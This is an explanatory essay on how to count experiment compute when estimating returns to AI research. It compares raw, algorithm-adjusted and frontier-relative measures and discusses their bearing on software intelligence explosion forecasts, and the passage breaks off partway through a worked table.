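# Raw or algorithm-adjusted compute: how to count experiments when measuring research input to AI progress

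## What is research input in AI, and why does the unit of compute matter?

Research input in AI is the effort that goes into finding better ways to build AI systems. It includes the work of researchers and engineers and the computing they use to test their ideas. Economists compare the growth of this input with the growth of its output, better algorithms, to estimate the returns to AI research. Measuring labor involves familiar problems, such as deciding how many junior researchers equal one senior researcher. Measuring compute is a more unusual problem because better algorithms change what a given amount of compute can do. For example, a lab that invents a training method twice as efficient can train the same test models on half the hardware. If the lab keeps all its hardware, its compute input is unchanged in raw units but doubles in algorithm-adjusted units, so the estimated returns to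 research depend on which unit is used.

### What labs use compute for

In AI, "compute" means both computing work and the hardware that does it. AI developers use it in three main ways. Final training runs produce the models the developer releases. Experiments test research ideas, often at small scale, before the developer commits to a final run. Inference is running a finished model, mostly to serve customers.

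Outsiders know only roughly how AI companies divide their compute spending. The research group Epoch AI used press reports and its own estimates to put OpenAI's 2024 cloud spending at about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs were also a minority at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had disclosed their spending before going public. Their share of R&D compute spending was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

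The remainder also covers generating synthetic training data and training models that never reach the public, so not all of it is experiments in the strict sense. It is also measured in dollars, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do (jobs fail, people debug, machines wait), so 90% of the spending buys less than 90% of the computing work. Even so, experiments are clearly a large input, and the hardware behind them has grown fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew roughly 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, with the 2025 total split about evenly between R&D and inference.

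Labs now run their own models as coding assistants and research agents. This is technically inference, but the models are doing a researcher's work, and growth models generally count it as labor. Under that convention, experiment compute (K) means only the computation used to test research ideas.

### Algorithmic efficiency

The physical unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that neural networks use. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

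Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches an old model's score with a quarter of the FLOP, A has quadrupled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. It halved about every nine months, close to the eight months that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from a broader set of models.

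Using a single number for A is a simplification, because efficiency gains may vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares training methods using a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) of compute to match what the old one achieves with C. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that halves the cost of training a tiny network but cuts the cost of training an enormous one tenfold. Most experiments are smaller than the runs they inform, so their efficiency gains may differ from those measured in a flagship model.

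### What "effective compute" can mean

Writers who adjust compute for better algorithms usually call the result "effective compute". The phrase has at least three meanings, which are easy to mix up because each involves multiplying a quantity of hardware by a measure of efficiency.

The oldest way of adjusting compute for algorithms concerns training. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared the cost of training 2018's models with what it would have cost to scale up 2012's models to the same capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly defines effective compute as the increase in training compute needed to match a given performance without algorithmic progress. Effective compute is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year and T is training FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with algorithms four times as efficient as in the base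 year counts as 4 × 10²⁵. The figure depends on the test used to measure performance.

Other papers use "effective compute" to measure labor, as the capacity to run models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) multiplies A by inference compute and divides by the compute that one automated researcher needs, which gives the number of copies a lab can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also measures effective compute in researcher-equivalents, but warns that its model does not describe how a shortage of training or experiment compute might hold back progress.

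The remaining meaning, which is the one at issue here, is experiment compute multiplied by a factor for how much more a FLOP of experiments achieves than it did in a base year. Whitfill and Wu call something close to it "effective research compute" in a footnote, but "algorithm-adjusted experiment compute" is a clearer name. An estimate of growth in effective *training* compute does not by itself establish how fast this quantity has grown.

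### The research equation

Most quantitative work on the payoff to AI research borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves. F is research input, a single index that combines experiment compute K with research labor L. Some versions put a constant in front to fix the units, which doesn't affect what follows.

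The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. When many teams work at once, some of them pursue the same idea. If λ = 1, no effort is duplicated, and doubling the input doubles the speed of progress. If λ = 0.5, a lab must quadruple its input to double the speed.

The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency, A^(−β) · F^λ. If β were zero, a fixed input would produce the same percentage growth forever, but if β is 1, that growth halves every time A doubles. Tadepalli mentions two easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicate text from training data scraped off the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

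### Returns to research

Neither λ nor β is easy to measure alone. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is easier to measure and matters most for forecasts. This ratio is the returns to research, meaning the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that a lab gets for each doubling of research input.

Applying the equation to data requires logarithmic growth rates. The growth rate of A, written g_A, is the rate at which the natural logarithm of A rises. A quantity that doubles every year has a growth rate of ln 2, about 0.69, and one that triples every year has a rate of ln 3, about 1.10. With these rates, the growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and the ratio of two rates is the number of times one quantity doubles for each doubling of the other. If A grows at 1.10 a year and F at 0.55, then A doubles twice in the time F takes to double once.

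The derivation takes three lines:

g_A = A^(−β) · F^λ

ln g_A = λ · ln F − β · ln A

0 = λ · g_F − β · g_A

The second line is the logarithm of the first. The third is the rate of change of the second when A grows steadily, because a constant g_A has a rate of change of zero. Rearranged, it reads

r = λ/β = g_A / g_F

So an analyst who knows how fast efficiency has grown, and how fast research input has grown, can divide one by the other.

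The simple ratio depends on the assumption of steady growth. Ho and Whitfill make this assumption but regard the evidence for it as quite weak, and they point out that reasoning models may have marked an acceleration. If progress was speeding up over the period, λ · g_F was larger than β · g_A, and the simple ratio understates r.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) uses a slightly different definition, which counts doublings of software per doubling of *cumulative* research effort. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative and current research effort grow at the same rate, so the two definitions give the same number.

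### Combining people and compute

To compute g_F one needs a rule for adding researchers to FLOP. The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard tool of economics:

F = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

The growth rate of research input F is then a weighted average of the growth rates of experiment compute K and staff L, g_F = ε · g_K + (1−ε) · g_L. The weight ε is the compute elasticity, the percentage rise in research input when experiment compute rises by 1%. If ε is two thirds, doubling compute alone raises F by 59%, doubling staff alone raises it by 26%, and doubling both doubles it.

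Nobody has measured ε by assigning compute at random, so analysts infer it from lab budgets. A lab that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between chips and salaries until an extra dollar on either yields the same gain. Under that condition, and if doubling both inputs doubles F, compute's share of research spending equals ε. Ho and Whitfill guess that the share is between 0.59 and 0.75, and use 0.67. Real labs may not optimize this precisely, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that lab budgets still reflect what the labs believe each input is worth. Counting experiments instead of FLOP changes g_K but not the cost share, because the chips cost the same number of dollars either way.

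Cobb-Douglas also contains an assumption about how well people can stand in for machines. The general measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the wage rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing lab raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. Cobb-Douglas sets σ to exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu use a more flexible form that allows any value:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

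Here γ sets the relative weight of compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits F however many researchers are added. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that with equal weights and σ = 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing, unlimited labor could speed up AI progress only about sixfold. Davidson thinks the manufacturing estimate is a poor guide to AI research, partly because researchers can run smaller experiments and factories have no equivalent option.

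### Why forecasters care about r

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software, with hardware held fixed. The idea is that once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems, and the larger workforce finds still better algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says this could produce years of advances in months or less, which could be too fast for society to adapt to. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

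The growing difficulty of finding ideas works against the loop. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still if the number of papers needed keeps growing at the same rate. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, which corresponds to r = 1.

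The research equation gives the same threshold. If research input is the number of AI researchers, and that number is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time when λ exceeds β, that is, when r is above 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so a modest change in how one counts research input can move a forecast across the threshold.

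Under Cobb-Douglas with K fixed, adding AI researchers raises F only in proportion to A^(1−ε), and Ho and Whitfill show that the condition for an explosion becomes (1−ε) · r > 1. At ε = 2/3, r would have to exceed 3. The number of FLOP is fixed by assumption, but K may not be. Davidson objects that research needs experiments, not FLOP as such, and that algorithms twice as efficient allow twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

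The unit of compute therefore affects the argument in two places, with opposite effects. Counting efficiency gains as extra experiment compute makes past input grow faster, which lowers the estimate of r. It also lets K keep growing after hardware stops growing, which lowers the value of r that an explosion requires. An analyst who makes the adjustment in only one place will get an answer that is wrong in a predictable direction.

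### Three ways to count

Suppose a lab uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year on experiments and 10²⁶ FLOP on its largest training run. A typical experiment trains a test model to a fixed standard and uses 10²⁴ FLOP, so the lab can run 500 a year. Its researchers then find a method that doubles A. The lab's staff and annual FLOP for experiments stay the same.

Raw experiment compute counts physical operations. The count was 5 × 10²⁶ both before and after the discovery, so by this measure the lab's input has not changed.

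Algorithm-adjusted experiment compute measures what those operations can do. If the new method works as well for test models as for big ones, each experiment now needs half as much compute, so the lab can run 1,000 a year and its compute input has doubled. The gain may carry over only partly, so the measure includes a pass-through, κ (kappa), which is the percentage rise in useful experiments per FLOP when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Adjusted compute is A^κ · K, where A is algorithmic efficiency and K is raw experiment compute. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, adjusted compute doubles at κ = 1, rises by 41% at κ = 0.5, and stays the same at κ = 0, as it would under the raw measure.

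Whitfill and Wu introduce the frontier-relative experiment count as an alternative to raw compute. It divides experiment compute by the compute of the largest training runs. The rationale is that a trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a lab needs experiments near the size of its flagship model. The lab in the example has enough compute for five such experiments. Whitfill and Wu also multiply the count by a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of the size are informative enough, the count is a thousand times higher.

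Doubling A does not directly change this ratio, because the gain applies to both the experiments and the flagship run. The count depends on how the lab responds. If the lab keeps its largest run at 10²⁶ FLOP, it gets a better model and the count stays at five. If it wants only last year's capability and halves the run, the count rises to ten. If it takes chips away from serving customers and doubles the run, the count drops to two and a half.

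If ε is two thirds and staff stays the same, the discovery doesn't change research input F when we count raw compute, but raises it by 59% when we count fully adjusted compute. With the frontier-relative count, F stays the same, rises by 59% or falls by 37%, depending on what the lab does with its largest run.

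## Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

The case for fully adjusting experiment compute comes from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where Davidson argues that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of experiments a lab can run at a given level of capability. Davidson concludes that a lab's supply of experiments can grow even when its stock of hardware is fixed.

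This amounts to claiming that κ, the pass-through from algorithmic efficiency to useful experiments per FLOP, equals 1. That requires the efficiency gains in flagship models to also appear in the models that researchers experiment on, and training to account for most of an experiment's compute. Researchers must also keep testing ideas on models at the old level of capability, instead of using the gain to train more capable ones. Davidson states this last condition himself, and skeptics reply that only experiments close to frontier size matter. Their reply concerns how big experiments need to be, which is a separate question from whether a given kind of experiment comes to need less compute. The second question is partly empirical.

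Davidson also expects abundant AI researchers to design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. That too would raise the number of useful experiments per FLOP, but the gain does not belong in κ because it would come from extra labor, not a higher A.

### Which gains reach which experiments

Davidson's argument best fits small pretraining runs. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. To test a new architecture, researchers train one small model with the change and one without it, then compare their errors. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop published innovations of this kind. All the models in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture of nearly every current language model, together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,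 at least 250,000 times less than GPT-4o's training run. Any improvement that works at this scale reduces the compute needed for the next test, provided researchers train their test models to a fixed level of performance. If they always train on the same number of words, they get a better test model for the same compute, and the number of experiments they can run stays the same.

Reinforcement learning runs use compute differently from pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, which is inference, and Denain and Wu assume that these runs use their chips much less fully than pretraining does. More efficient pretraining does little for such a run directly, but it can help indirectly, because the model must already succeed some of the time to have any successes to learn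 from. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, argues that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works very poorly, or not at all, below a certain scale. If better pretraining lets a smaller model succeed often enough to learn, each attempt takes less compute.

Labs also run models to write or filter training data. This work is all inference, and it takes less compute when a smaller model can do it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that inference efficiency improves about threefold a year, and attributes most of that to distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Distillation reduces the compute a lab needs to generate data only if the lab has access to the larger model.

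Evaluation, or testing a model on benchmarks, is also inference, and here the pass-through could even be negative because reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. According to one estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but it substantially increased the compute needed for inference. An analyst who counts that switch as a rise in A should also count the extra compute used on every test question.

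Some experiments involve almost no training. A kernel, for example, is a low-level program that carries out an operation on a chip. A faster kernel gives the same mathematical result as the old one, so engineers can check it with a few passes through a model. Barnett found that 9 of 36 innovations used in two leading open model families needed a negligible number of FLOP to develop, mostly for this reason. Some still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory across many chips, used negligible FLOP but required hardware capable of 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. More efficient training algorithms would not have reduced the number of chips those engineers had to reserve.

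A measures training efficiency, so it is the wrong multiplier for much of the experiment compute, which goes to inference. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate variables, each with its own research process. Multiplying all experiment compute by training efficiency gives the right answer for inference-heavy experiments only if the two kinds of efficiency rise at the same rate.

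If a lab runs its experiments in fixed proportions, the overall pass-through is an average over the kinds of experiment, weighted by their shares of compute:

κ = s₁κ₁ + s₂κ₂ + …

Here s₁ is the share of experiment compute that goes to the first kind and κ₁ is its pass-through. The average, κ, changes as A grows. Suppose half the compute goes to small pretraining runs with a pass-through of 1, and half to work with a pass-through of 0, so that κ starts at 0.5. If A then quadruples, the pretraining runs need a quarter of the compute they did before, and the other work needs the same amount. Together they need 62.5% as much compute as before, so the lab can run 60% more of both with the compute it has. If κ had stayed at 0.5, the lab could have run 100% more. Pretraining runs now take only a fifth of the compute, so κ has fallen to 0.2. A lab can partly offset this by shifting toward the experiments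 that now need less compute, but only to the extent that those can answer the same questions.

### What labs spend experiment compute on

Using this average requires knowing the shares, but the public evidence gives only their total. Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI in 2024 on press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed a two-year schedule and therefore counted $2 billion for research compute. Since nobody outside the company knew how OpenAI separated training from research, Epoch combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute, then subtracted its own estimate of the cost of the final training runs. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

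That method can show that about 90% of the money went to something other than final runs, but not how much of that went to small pretraining runs and how much to reinforcement learning or data generation. The same limit applies to the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied. Cunningham and colleagues surveyed the available data and also say that the composition of experimental compute is unclear. At MiniMax, one video model accounted for about 40% of the compute used for final runs, but nearly all the evidence on pass-through concerns text.

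The mix has probably been changing as well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. OpenAI was putting more effort into post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Such inference counts as labor in growth models, so a lab's total research compute is becoming a worse measure of its experiment compute.

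### Efficiency gains in small models and large ones

Researchers have good measurements for only one kind of experiment, small pretraining runs, and these suggest a pass-through well below 1. The main source is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components one at a time for older ones, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most individual changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modeling before the transformer, they improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7. Adding generous estimates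 from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word) brought the total to 76. The 22,000 they were trying to explain is about 290 times larger.

Their explanation is that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted a curve to each. A model's excess error, above the minimum that the randomness of text imposes, fell as a power of training compute C:

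excess error = B · C^(−a)

The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, and B is a constant that differs between the two. Setting the two errors equal shows how much less compute the transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with C:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

The transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A transformer with its components restored to their 2017 form had almost the same exponent as the modern one, which suggests that later changes to the architecture help about equally at every size.

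The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. At the scale of large 2023 models, about 10²² FLOP, the new rule accounts for a factor of 3.7 and the switch to transformers for a factor of 352. All the changes together account for a factor of 3,360 at that scale, but only about 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

These figures give a rough value of κ for small pretraining experiments. If frontier efficiency rose 3,360-fold while the cost of a small run fell 20-fold, then

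κ = ln 20 / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.37

Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency at the frontier allowed about 29% more small experiments per FLOP, not 100%. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the same research as algorithmic efficiency improving by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier, which gives a κ of 0.44. Their frontier rate corresponds to the 22,000-fold estimate, and the 3,360-fold total that Gundlach's team could account for corresponds to a factor of 2.1 a year.

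κ falls below 1 because part of the measured growth in A involves no new idea. Once a lab has adopted the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM keeps growing as long as the lab's training runs grow. A researcher who runs the same small experiment every year gets none of this gain, because the advantage at that size has not changed. In an extreme example from Gundlach's team, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models gains efficiency at 63% a year measured against an LSTM, but the gain over an ordinary transformer is a constant factor of two, so growth against that baseline is zero. Because the trend depends entirely on the baseline, calculating κ requires using the same one for small and large runs.

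Pass-through should also be higher for bigger experiments. Using an earlier version of the MIT results, Tillman calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP and every 7 months at the frontier. That implies a κ a little over 0.5.

The frontier figure extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude from the MIT experiments, which took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller, with the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The corresponding range for κ is 0.29 to 0.48. The extrapolation could also have errors that this range doesn't cover. Tillman notes that the team credited mixture-of-experts models with a constant factor of two, while other researchers have estimated that the gain grows with compute, with figures of 7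 and 20 at large scale. Using those larger gains would lower κ.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar view from different evidence. Josephson and his colleagues at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, reviewed the designs of several model families and sorted innovations into those that help at any size and those that help only with large amounts of compute. They then tested some of them on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three innovations from the first group together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the second group did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent innovations give gains of 10 to 50 times or more for labs with enough compute, and guesses that they account for perhaps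 99% of the historical total.

The XLab result supports a low κ less strongly than it first appears to. The team tested only one size of model, so the large-scale gains come from other people's papers. Multi-query attention, one of the innovations that did nothing, was designed to save memory, which is plentiful when the model is small. FlashAttention, one of the innovations that helped, performs equivalent operations faster, so some of the 3.5 is probably saved time rather than saved FLOP. The XLab team also classed the transformer as compute-dependent, but the MIT experiments found it several times better than an LSTM even in tiny models, so its pass-through, though low, is not zero.

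A more serious piece of evidence against a low κ is that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, as the previous section mentioned. That is about 2.5 times a year, almost as fast as the usual estimates for the frontier, and it would put κ close to 1. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the fall came from the switch to transformers, which dominates the MIT results. GPT-2 is also a realistic size for an experiment, since Barnett found that about half of the innovations in his catalog took no more compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train. However, Cunningham and colleagues describe the figure as a fall in training time, so it may include better use of the hardware. It also covers three years after the MIT data end. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a κ of 0.37 for experiments of that size.

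### Better data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes to the algorithms alone explain this, since the two models look fairly similar. He thinks that better data and algorithms whose benefits depend on scale both contributed, but isn't convinced that they account for the whole gain.

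The two explanations have opposite implications for κ. Scale-dependent algorithms improve small experiments very little, but researchers can train a small model on cleaner data as easily as a large one. If most of the progress came from data, the pass-through could be close to 1. It could even exceed 1, because a paper Tillman cites found that filtering data helps at small scale and loses its value as compute grows.

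Ho takes the data explanation from Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Labs have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and companies that supply training data have revenues in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Ho adds that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little. That is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms, whose gains come when compute grows. Millidge sees signs of a shift back toward algorithms, as large labs adopt bigger changes to model architecture and a new training method called Muon becomes more common.

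Synthetic data and distillation complicate the accounting. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier Google model, using 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. A lab that already has the large model needs only that 3% to train the small one, and experiments on the small one also take little compute. The saving for the field as a whole depends on somebody having trained the large model.

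### Is the past pass-through a guide to the future?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion need a value of κ for a period when hardware has stopped growing, and this value may differ from the historical one. Cunningham and colleagues offer a deliberately extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, then add nothing until the lab has more compute. In this model, algorithmic progress at fixed compute would eventually stop reducing the compute needed for anything, including experiments.

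The same authors also suggest a reason for optimism. Labs may have found algorithms that favor large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. A lab stuck with the same chips for years would look for methods that make small runs more effective, much as university groups do now. Economists use the term directed technical change for this tendency of research to shift toward whatever brings the largest return. If the authors are right, κ reflects what labs have been looking for as well as the nature of the algorithms, and it would rise once compute stopped growing. Nobody has tested this at a frontier lab.

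Scale also affects how much a researcher learns from each experiment, which a simple count doesn't capture. Tillman points out that a scale-dependent improvement is easier to detect in a larger run because it beats a well-tuned older method by a wider margin, and a threefold gain is much less likely to be luck than a 10% gain. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. When better algorithms let a lab run twice as many small tests, some of the extra results won't hold for the flagship model, so the number of useful experiments less than doubles.

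### Counting experiments directly

All of these values of κ are inferred from the compute needed to train models. A direct measurement would count how many experiments of a fixed kind and standard a lab completes per FLOP each year. No such data series has turned up, and Cunningham and colleagues do not include one in their list of existing data on AI research inputs.

The closest evidence is Barnett's catalog, which covers innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and dates each one by its original paper. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used in experiments for each innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Taken at face value, this means that each FLOP contributed about 60% less to an innovation each year, the opposite of what we would expect from Davidson's argument.

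But the trend does not measure κ. Researchers had more hardware each year and chose to run larger experiments, or more of them per paper, and Barnett's totals do not distinguish between larger experiments and more numerous ones. The compute needed for a fixed experiment could have been falling quickly the whole time. The catalog also includes only experiments published by the inventors of successful ideas. It omits failed ideas, early exploration and later tests at larger scale, which may well use most of the experiment compute at a frontier lab.

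## Should experiments be counted relative to frontier training runs?

Counting experiments relative to frontier training runs assumes that useful experiments must get larger as the flagship model does. If so, a lab gains little from being able to run more small ones.

### The formula

Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run as

E = x · K_research / K_training

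Here K_research is experiment compute, K, and K_training is the compute of a frontier training run, T. The factor x is how many times smaller than the frontier run an experiment can be and still be informative. Each experiment then uses T/x, and the lab can run x · K/T of them. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a lab has as much compute for experiments as for training, so it can run one experiment at full size. If its researchers can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000 and the lab can run 1,000 experiments.

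Whitfill and Wu point out that the value of x does not affect their conclusions as long as it stays constant. What matters is growth:

g_E = g_x + g_K − g_T

With x constant, the count rises only when experiment compute grows faster than the flagship run.

Much of the dispute over this measure is about whether x is constant. If an informative experiment needs the same number of FLOP however large the flagship gets, x rises in proportion to T, and E grows as fast as raw experiment compute. If it instead needs a model of fixed capability, better algorithms reduce the FLOP required, and E can grow as fast as fully adjusted compute. All three measures fit the same formula, with different assumptions about how big an experiment has to be.

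Whitfill and Wu had no data on how E has changed over time, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to four labs in every year from 2014 to 2024. This fixes K/T at one third, which they warn amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments. The value of K/T is also uncertain. If final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, as Epoch AI estimates, K/T could be as high as 9, which is 27 times the value they used.

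### Why algorithmic efficiency cancels

Better algorithms help the flagship run as well as the experiments. When algorithmic efficiency is A, the lab's experiment compute is worth A · K in base-year terms and its flagship run is worth A · T. Dividing one by the other gives

(A · K) / (A · T) = K / T

Chan and colleagues note for this reason that better algorithms do not by themselves remove a shortage of near-frontier experiments.

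The cancellation is exact only if experiments and the flagship run benefit equally from better algorithms, a reasonable assumption when they are close in size. Much smaller experiments benefit less. If experiment size has to grow in proportion to the flagship's *effective* compute, the ratio becomes A^(κ−1) · K/T, where κ is the pass-through of algorithmic gains to small experiments. At κ = 0.37, each doubling of A would reduce the count by 35%.

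The cancellation also assumes that the lab uses the gain to train a better flagship. It could freeze the flagship's capability instead and train it ever more cheaply. Holding A · T at a constant level Q means that T = Q/A, so

E = x · K / (Q/A) = x · A · K / Q

If a lab holds the capability of its flagship training run fixed, the number of flagship-size experiments it can run rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. For example, suppose a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run five such experiments and triples A every year. After three years, its flagship run is 1/27 of the original size, so it can run 135 experiments of that size. If it instead keeps the flagship run at its original size, it can still run only five, but the flagship has 27 times the effective training compute.

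Labs have not held frontier capability fixed in the past. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But the fixed-capability case matters for forecasts with fixed hardware, because a software intelligence explosion could continue for a while with copies of the same AI researcher that need less compute, without smarter ones. A lab that tried this would risk falling behind its competitors. It would also lose some of its efficiency gains as it shrank its runs, because some algorithms work best at large scale. When it went back to a full-size run, it would be relying on methods it had tested only on much smaller models.

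### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

A lab that relied only on small runs would pursue some ideas that fail in large models and reject advances that, Josephson argues, show their value only at scale.

But an idea can work better at large scale and still be easy to discover at small scale, as the transformer was. Multi-query attention didn't help Josephson's small model, but an engineer can calculate how much memory it would save in a large model without training one. These may be unusually easy cases, since the biggest improvements are the most likely to stand out in a small test.

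Davidson makes two replies to the near-frontier argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. One is that labs may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of their compute, which would mean a rising x in the formula. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* gave this some support. They expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labor, but thought that AI could get significantly more out of limited compute, for example by running smaller experiments or by working on scaffolding, the software around a model, which can improve without large experiments.

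Davidson also replies that the argument doesn't fit the past ten years. In that time, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

### A lab whose largest run outgrows its compute

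A worked example shows how quickly the count can fall. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a lab's R&D compute grows at that rate, while its largest run, done once a year, grows 4.5-fold each time. In the first year, the largest run uses a tenth of R&D compute and experiments use the rest. The table measures compute in multiples of the first year's largest run.

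| Year | R&D compute | Largest run (T) | Experiment compute (K) | Full-size experiments (K/T) | Experiments at 1/1,000 of current flagship | Experiments at 1/1,000 of first flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9.0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 33 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 6.3 | 6,300 | 28,500 |
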